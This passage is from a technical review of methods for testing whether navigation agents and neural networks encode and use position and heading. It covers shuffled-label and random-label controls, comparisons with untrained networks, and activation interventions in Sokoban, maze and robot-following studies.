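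Shuffling is the most common of these. In *Bayesian decoding of marmoset position from individual recording days*, Courellis, Nummela and colleagues (2019) reconstructed marmosets' paths from brain recordings and compared each result with reconstructions from shuffled cell activity. Shuffling is a fair test if the samples are independent, but successive steps of a walk are not.

Suppose a readout has 30 features that change slowly and have nothing to do with position. With n independent samples, they explain about 30/n of the variance in the fitting data by chance. If the recording has 10,000 steps, shuffling the labels gives a chance level of 0.3%. But if the agent moves so slowly that the recording contains only the equivalent of 50 independent samples, the true chance level is about 60%. Shifting the labels reveals this problem, but holding out random steps doesn't, as the previous section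 explained. If there are many short episodes, the researcher can instead pair the features from one episode with the positions from another.

Shuffling heading labels within each place is a useful control for heading readouts. If an agent almost always faces east in one room and west in the other, a readout that detects only the room will predict heading well. It will do equally well after the shuffle, because each room keeps the same mix of headings. If a readout predicts the real labels better than the shuffled ones, it must be using information about heading beyond which room the agent is in.

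*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applied this idea to language models. Its readouts predicted whether copying an internal state from a chain of reasoning into another run would succeed. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a readout could score well just by detecting how early a state came. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same point in the chain. All 50 readouts in the main analysis scored higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. The average difference was 0.26 to 0.28, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

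### Random-label tasks and their limits

The random-label task comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which studied readouts that identify a word's part of speech from a language model's features. For the control, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence, so the readout could succeed only by memorising each word's label. They call the real accuracy minus the control accuracy "selectivity".

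| Readout | Real task | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network scored only 0.1 points higher than the linear readout on the real task but was far better at memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer reduced memorising, but dropout, a popular regularisation method, did not reliably do so.

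Researchers can adapt the control task to navigation by giving each spot on the floor a random label. This control makes more sense when the same spots appear in both the fitting and test data, for instance with some headings used for fitting and others for testing. If the test spots are missing from the fitting data, as in Luo and colleagues' experiment, no readout can predict their labels better than chance. That split already prevents a readout from succeeding by memorising spots.

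Low selectivity is also ambiguous for position. It can occur even when location is encoded as clearly as possible, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes it to mean that we can't tell whether the readout relied on spurious features. For example, the previous section's agent has one feature for each spot, so a linear readout learns any labelling of the spots perfectly and selectivity is zero.

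In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a language study, the readout scored 74% on random labels. This made it look like the least selective readout, while the other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that features can't contain the information needed for a random labelling. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best strategy on such a task is pure memorisation, which makes it a poor stand-in for a natural task. For a navigation agent, the untrained network and the raw image are usually better baselines than random labels.

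### Measuring what training adds

For a fair comparison, every network should receive the same images. If each agent explores on its own, a trained one may head for the goal while an untrained one wanders, so their readouts would be fitted to data from different positions. The researcher should also choose the ridge penalty separately for each set of features and repeat the untrained control with many random seeds.

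*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the repeated controls into a significance test. If B untrained networks serve as controls, and m of them score at least as high as the trained one, then

p = (1 + m) / (B + 1)

The lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, with 20 untrained networks and 0.0099 with 100. The test can change a conclusion. For example, linear readouts from every layer of the language model BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than readouts from 100 randomly initialised copies.

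The same paper also tested geographic coordinates, which resemble positions on a floor plan. Linear readouts predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's features for their names. R² was about 0.45 on the input features, before any of the model's main layers. Layers with random weights lowered it to about 0.38, while the trained layers instead raised it slightly. By the end, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, which shows that a highly significant difference can be small in practical terms.

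That test used random weights only in the main layers. Its input features came from the trained model, so the geography in them came from training. Randomising all of a navigation agent's layers measures the effect of training as a whole, while randomising only the last layer measures what that layer learned.

Even when trained and untrained networks give equally accurate readouts, training may have made the information more compact. *Time Makes Space* (2024) shows how to measure this for single units by scoring the inputs and the trained units in the same way. The inputs to its network were weakly tuned to location, with an average spatial information score of 0.29. After training, about 10% of the hidden units were active, and about 80% of those scored above 5. Part of the increase may come from the units being silent in most of the room, which raises such scores. For whole feature vectors,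 the researcher can plot the readout's error against the number of principal components it receives. If the readout needs 10 components from the trained network but 200 from the untrained one to reach the same accuracy, training has moved position information into the directions where the features vary most.

Training may also reduce the number of samples a readout needs. Zhang and Bowman had found that small fitting sets separated trained features from random ones, so Hewitt and Liang repeated their own fits with about 10% and 1% of the data. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) combines accuracy and effort in one number, the bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the features. This description is shorter when position is easier to learn from the features, even if the final accuracy is the same.

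To test robustness, the researcher can change the lighting or wall textures, or add noise to the images, and apply the old readout without refitting it. Ding's experiment with spheres showed that a readout that does well in familiar conditions can fail badly in new ones. A readout from an untrained network might fail in this way because the network hasn't been trained to ignore wall colour.

Finally, the researcher can freeze each extractor, train a new policy on its features, and compare how well the agents navigate. Lange and colleagues' experiment with slow features and PCA comes close to this. Both agents received 32 numbers from which heading was linearly readable, and both had the same two layers of 64 units, but in StarMazeArm the PCA agent needed more than ten times as many steps. The features clearly weren't equally useful, even though heading could be read equally well from both.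 Adding a frozen NatureCNN with random weights would have shown how much of the trained version's performance depended on its learned features.

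## Testing whether the agent uses the information

Researchers can test in two ways whether an agent uses the position and heading encoded in its features. They can measure how well it navigates, which is easy to do but hard to interpret. Or they can change the features while the agent is running and check whether its actions change as predicted.

### How well the agents navigated

Lange and colleagues measured performance by the average number of steps per episode. For comparison, they ran 100 agents that moved at random. They estimated the optimum by steering the agent themselves for ten episodes per task, using a top view that showed both the agent and the cube.

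| Task | hSFA | NatureCNN | CustomCNN | PCA | Random movement | Optimal (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarMazeArm | 69 (52–82) | 415 (270–592) | 652 (288–1,487) | 773 (621–1,069) | 1,134 | 36 |
| StarMazeRandom | 147 (92–227) | 309 (226–430) | 364 (194–443) | 1,005 (911–1,099) | 1,073 | 16 |
| WallGap | 277 (184–300) | 266 (233–300) | 300 (299–300) | 179 (168–191) | 300 | 76 |
| FourColoredRooms | 232 (225–239) | 187 (178–201) | 237 (211–250) | 222 (212–233) | 231 | 53 |

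The figures for trained agents are means over five random seeds, with the best and worst agent in brackets.

On StarMazeArm, even the slowest hSFA agent was more than three times as fast as the best agent with any other extractor. But in FourColoredRooms, the hSFA agents did no better than random movement, although their features distinguished all four rooms. PCA's heading readout was about as accurate as hSFA's, but the PCA agents were the slowest of the trained agents on StarMazeArm and the fastest on WallGap.

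Some of the means come from very uneven results. The five hSFA agents on WallGap averaged 277 steps, but the best averaged 184, so the other four must have averaged about 300, which is the step limit. Those four learned practically nothing from the same features that the best agent used. With five seeds, one lucky or unlucky agent can change the ranking.

### Reasoning back from performance to features

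Heading can be read out accurately from PCA's features, which contradicts Lange and colleagues' inference that agents were slow in StarMazeArm because heading was poorly encoded. The same reasoning would imply that PCA encodes location and heading better than hSFA in WallGap, which doesn't fit the activation maps or the linear readouts.

The behaviour of the best agents explains the WallGap result better. The PCA agent wandered until it saw the gap between the rooms, walked to it, and wandered again until it saw the cube. This strategy needs neither position nor heading. The hSFA agent sometimes walked directly to the gap but more often set off in the wrong direction, likely because of aliasing, since the agent's features were the same in both rooms.

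Lange and colleagues also point to differences in how well the extractors detect the target. They fitted hSFA to images without the cube, and in FourColoredRooms the best hSFA agent did not react when the cube came into view. NatureCNN learned from reward, and its agent walked straight to a visible cube. But the hSFA agent approached visible cubes in StarMazeRandom, so its features must carry some information about them.

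Their third explanation is that the agent lacks memory, since an agent searching four rooms benefits from remembering where it has already looked. This explanation is incomplete, because an agent that used its position and heading could tour the rooms in a fixed order without memory by always leaving each room through the same gap. The best hSFA agent did not try to search other rooms, so it apparently did not use the useful position information it had.

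StarMazeArm provides better evidence that the agent uses this information. The cube is always at the end of the same arm, and the best hSFA agent immediately turned towards it even when it was out of sight. Without memory or a visible cube, the agent can choose the correct turn only if its features depend on the direction it faces.

The episode lengths don't establish that the agent uses this information. An agent that always turned left until it recognised the view down the correct arm would need about 12 turns on average, compared with 6 for an agent that turned the shorter way. The hSFA agents were 33 steps slower than the human players, so the average episode length could hide this 6-step difference. A count of correct first turns would have been more informative and easy to collect.

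Poor performance is even harder to interpret, because navigation also depends on the policy, the reward and the length of training. Singh's planner, for example, often failed despite a near-perfect position readout.

### How to rotate the encoded heading

The intervention changes only the part of the feature vector that encodes heading and leaves the camera image unchanged. It uses the two linear readouts described earlier, ŝ for the sine of the heading and ĉ for the cosine.

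1. Fit ŝ and ĉ to samples in which the agent faces every direction at every position.
2. Find two directions in feature space, u and v. Adding u to the features raises ĉ by 1 without changing ŝ, and adding v raises ŝ by 1 without changing ĉ.
3. Choose an angle θ and compute the rotated values:

   ĉ′ = ĉ cos θ − ŝ sin θ

   ŝ′ = ĉ sin θ + ŝ cos θ

4. Replace the features f with

   f′ = f + (ĉ′ − ĉ) u + (ŝ′ − ŝ) v

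   and let the policy choose an action from f′.
5. Compare that action with a prediction made beforehand, and with the actions that follow random changes of the same length as f′ − f.

For example, an agent in the middle of the star maze faces north and the target arm lies to the east, so the agent should turn right. The readouts are ĉ = 0 and ŝ = 1, and a rotation by 180 degrees changes them to 0 and −1, the values for south. If the agent uses this encoding of heading, it should now turn left, although the camera image has not changed. The cube should be out of sight during the test, since an agent that sees it can approach it without using heading.

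Repeating the test with many angles makes it stricter. As θ increases in steps of 15 degrees, the agent should switch between turning left, walking forward and turning right at predictable angles. A random change might flip one turn by chance but is very unlikely to reproduce the whole pattern.

For NatureCNN, the researcher can calculate the effect without running the agent. Its policy is a single linear layer, so if wₖ is the weight vector for action k, the rotation changes that action's score by

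(ĉ′ − ĉ)(wₖ · u) + (ŝ′ − ŝ)(wₖ · v)

If wₖ · u is the same for all three actions, and so is wₖ · v, the rotation cannot change the agent's choice. The hSFA and PCA agents have two further layers of 64 units, so the researcher has to run these agents' policies on the edited features to see whether the rotation changes their choices.

Lange and colleagues did not try this rotation. It would be most interesting on their hSFA and PCA agents in StarMazeArm, because heading can be read about equally well from both extractors, but only the hSFA agent seemed to act on it. If that impression is right, the rotation should redirect the hSFA agent and have little effect on the PCA agent.

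### Edits that create unfamiliar features

Many choices of u and v satisfy step 2, and some produce features that never occur in practice. For example, the first of two features might be a heading signal plus the scene's brightness, and the second the brightness alone. A readout recovers the heading signal by subtracting the second feature from the first. The shortest edit that raises this readout by 1 adds 0.5 to the first feature and subtracts 0.5 from the second. A real turn that raised the heading signal by 1 would add 1 to the first feature and leave the second unchanged. The edit therefore also imitates a darker scene, and the agent might react to the darkness.

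It is safer to reverse the regression and predict each feature from the cosine and sine of the heading. This shows how the features change on average when the agent turns, and the researcher can build u and v from those changes.

The path between two headings also matters. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares moving a network's activity in a straight line with moving it along the curved surface where its real activity lies. Halfway along a straight line from east to west, the encoded sine and cosine are both zero, which doesn't correspond to any heading. Rotating the vector they form avoids this because its length stays constant.

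A simple check is to measure how far the edited features are from the nearest recorded ones. If they are much farther away than recorded features are from one another, the agent may be reacting to how unusual they are. Random changes of equal length are only a partial control for this. NatureCNN's outputs vary mostly along a few directions, so most random changes will be in directions where the features hardly ever vary. These changes could disrupt the agent more than the heading edit does, so a second control should alter something that normally varies, such as brightness.

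Even a successful edit may work differently from a real turn. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) raises this problem for language models, where an added vector can change behaviour without recreating activity that the model naturally uses. An edit can also fail when the agent does use heading, if the agent computes it from other features that still indicate the true heading after the edit.

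### Changing the plans of a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) combines readouts, a raw-observation baseline and interventions to study an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The agent sees the whole 8 by 8 board in symbolic form, with four boxes and four targets. Its own position is part of the input, so reading that position out of its features would prove little.

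They therefore tested for information about the future. For each square, one readout predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either could also predict that this would never happen. The network has three recurrent layers, each with 32 numbers per square, and each readout used only one layer's 32 numbers for that square.

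These readouts did far better than equivalent ones given the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares helped the raw-board readouts considerably but hardly helped the network readouts, which suggests that the network stores each square's information at the matching place in its memory.

To change the agent's plan for a square, Bush and colleagues added the readout's weight vector for the desired answer to the 32 numbers at that square. They designed levels with a short route and a long one. At every step, they added the "never" vector along the short route, and they added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent took that route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. They made 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

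| Layer changed | Agent's route: readout vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: readout vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were about as long as the readout vectors, and their success rates were surprisingly high. These rates also varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points for the agent's route, so some random vectors must have redirected the agent in a large share of the levels. This may be because almost any strong disturbance along the short route can put the agent off it. Without this control, a reader might have attributed the whole 94.6% to the meaning of the readout vectors.

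The margin over random vectors is still large in most cases, and in the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the readouts revealed a new plan along the long route after the intervention. This is strong evidence that the agent uses information about its future moves. The experiment did not test whether the agent uses information about its present position or heading.

### Moving the goal inside a maze-solving network

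*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) changed where an agent went by editing its activations. The agent, a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters, receives an image of the whole maze and has to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

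Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 that were active at the location of the cheese. They copied the activations of these 11 channels from one maze into another and checked the agent's preferred action at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. Across 200 mazes, the action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the source maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

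The 40% understates how much the agent uses the channels, because the next step toward the new cheese location is often the same as the next step toward the old one. The 11% shows that the channels also carry some other information about the maze. One advantage of this control over a random vector is that the copied activations come from real mazes.

A much smaller edit also worked. Setting one of the 32,768 activations to +5.5 often made the agent walk to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. The researchers tuned the value by hand on one maze. The edit worked less well for places far from the usual path to the top right corner.

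In 13 by 13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average probability per step of 0.647 for following the direct path to the chosen square, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Both averages are geometric means. Placing real cheese at the square had a stronger effect, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

Some edits worked in only one direction. Mini and colleagues computed the difference between the activations with and without cheese. Subtracting it made the agent seek the cheese less, but adding it did not make the agent seek the cheese more. A test of encoded heading should therefore include several angles in both directions.

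These experiments show that the network uses an encoded location of the goal. They don't test whether it encodes the agent's own position in a form that a similar edit could change.

### Passing an agent's memory to another agent

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) studied agents that navigate 3D copies of real houses without a camera. At each step, the agent receives its position and heading relative to its starting point, and the coordinates of its goal. Since position and heading are given, the question is whether the agent's memory contains a usable map of the surroundings.

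The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes in unfamiliar houses. Their path efficiency was 62.9%, where 100% means always reaching the goal by the shortest path. When the researchers limited the memory to a single step, the agents almost never succeeded. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels 89 metres on average.

Limiting the agent's memory directly tests whether the agent uses it, but a policy trained with full memory might do badly just because it is not used to a shorter one. The researchers partly addressed this by training agents with limited memory from the start. Even agents with 256 steps of memory, the longest the researchers could train, did not match those with unrestricted memory.

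In the main experiment, an agent walked from a start to a goal, and a second agent then began at the same start with a copy of the first agent's final memory. The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%. It took shortcuts and skipped many of the first agent's detours. It did equally well walking the route in reverse, so the memory was more than a list of moves to repeat.

About nine of the 22 percentage points in the increase from 62.9% to 85.0% came from something other than useful memory. One control group of second agents started with an empty memory, and another started with a memory produced by an untrained network that the researchers had led along the same path. Second agents given the real memory did about 13 points better than both groups, which puts the controls at roughly 72%.

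The second agent was also trained to use the memory it received. The experiment shows that the memory contains information another agent can learn to use, but not that the first agent uses all of it. In this respect, the second agent resembles a very capable readout that outputs navigation instead of coordinates.

*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Li and Liu, 2025) avoids this problem by putting a memory back into the same agent. The agent sees only a 3 by 3 window of a 10 by 10 maze. Each time it reaches the goal, it returns to the start with its memory intact, and its route normally settles after about 250 steps. When Li and Liu began an episode with a memory from a settled route, the route settled after about 50.

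They then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds matching directions in two sets of data, to identify the parts of the memory that corresponded most closely to the shape of the agent's routes.

| Memory at the start of the episode | Most common time to settle |
|---|---|
| Empty | About 250 steps |
| Copied from a settled route | About 50 steps |
| Copied, with only the route-related part kept | About 50 steps |
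| Copied, with only the route-related part randomised | About 250 steps |

The versions in the third and fourth rows both contain random noise, so noise alone can't explain why the fourth was slow. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports what appears to be the same experiment with the same figures, so the two papers should count as one result.

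Li and Liu conclude that the agent uses encoded direction and obstacles, but the experiment supports the more general claim that it uses stored information about a route. They matched the memory to pictures of whole routes, which combine directions, distances and turns. Changing only the encoded direction would test separately whether the agent uses it.

### Interventions on position and heading in 2026

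As of early December 2026, no published experiment seems to have rotated the encoded heading of an agent trained by reinforcement learning, or shifted its encoded position, and compared the result with that of random changes. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) edits the activations of a grid-world policy and includes a random baseline, but the edits are meant to change which of two routes the agent prefers. The closest experiments on position and heading use language models and robots.

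Arghal and colleagues ran a patching experiment on a language model, using pairs of mazes that differed in where the agent or the goal stood and that required different moves. They copied the model's activations from one maze into its run on the other. The model's action changed only when they copied all layers at once. Copying a single layer failed to change it in all 456 runs, even at the words that described the changed squares.

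The success of copying all layers is little evidence about whether the model uses position. Copying every layer at the words that describe the maze is almost the same as showing the model a different maze, and copying every layer just before the answer may only transfer a finished decision.

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports a clearer effect in a language model that solved spatial problems in text. Removing the most important spatial features reduced accuracy on orientation tasks by 29%, while removing non-spatial features had a negligible effect. This suggests that the model uses spatial information, but removing features can't show whether changing the encoded heading would change the answer to match.

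*Knocked Off Course* (Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar, November 2026) reports the most relevant test. It involved three models that steer a simulated robot as it follows a person. The researchers suddenly rotated the robot, as a bump might, so that the person disappeared from view. To recover, the robot had to turn back the other way.

Linear readouts could recover the direction of a sudden rotation from the models' activity deep inside the network. This information would have been useful, because a simple controller that knew the true direction found the person again more often than one that guessed, for every model and dataset. Yet after the rotation, the models turned back only slightly more often than chance.

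To test whether the models used the direction, Zlotnikov and colleagues created a mirrored version of each event, with the rotation to the other side and all earlier images unchanged. They copied parts of the models' activity from the mirrored event into the original and measured

M = Σ sign(D) Δ / Σ |D|

Here D is how much the complete mirroring changed the robot's turn in an event, Δ is how much the copied part changed it, and the sums run over all events. M is 1 if the copied part reproduces the whole effect and 0 if it has no effect on average.

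In the later layers, copying the whole activity at the point of decision gave an M of 0.73 to 1, while copying only the component the readout identified gave less than 0.03. Strengthening this component never produced more corrective turns, and erasing it changed their share by at most one percentage point. The turns mainly followed where the person appeared in the image.

The direction of the rotation was thus linearly readable and useful, but the models hardly used the component that encoded it. This is strong evidence that a good readout doesn't show that a model uses the information, though the result concerns a change of heading, not heading in the room's fixed frame. The researchers note that the models could use the rotation in a non-linear or more widely distributed form.

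They then trained one of the models further, on data equal in size to 1.7% of its original training set. In two versions, the model first had to write down how it had moved and which side the person was on. The robot succeeded more often after a rotation, but the component identified by the readout still carried less than 1% of the effect. The written statement now influenced the robot's actions more than that component did. When the researchers swapped "left" and "right" in the statement after a sudden rotation, the robot's first turn reversed in 68% to 84% of events.
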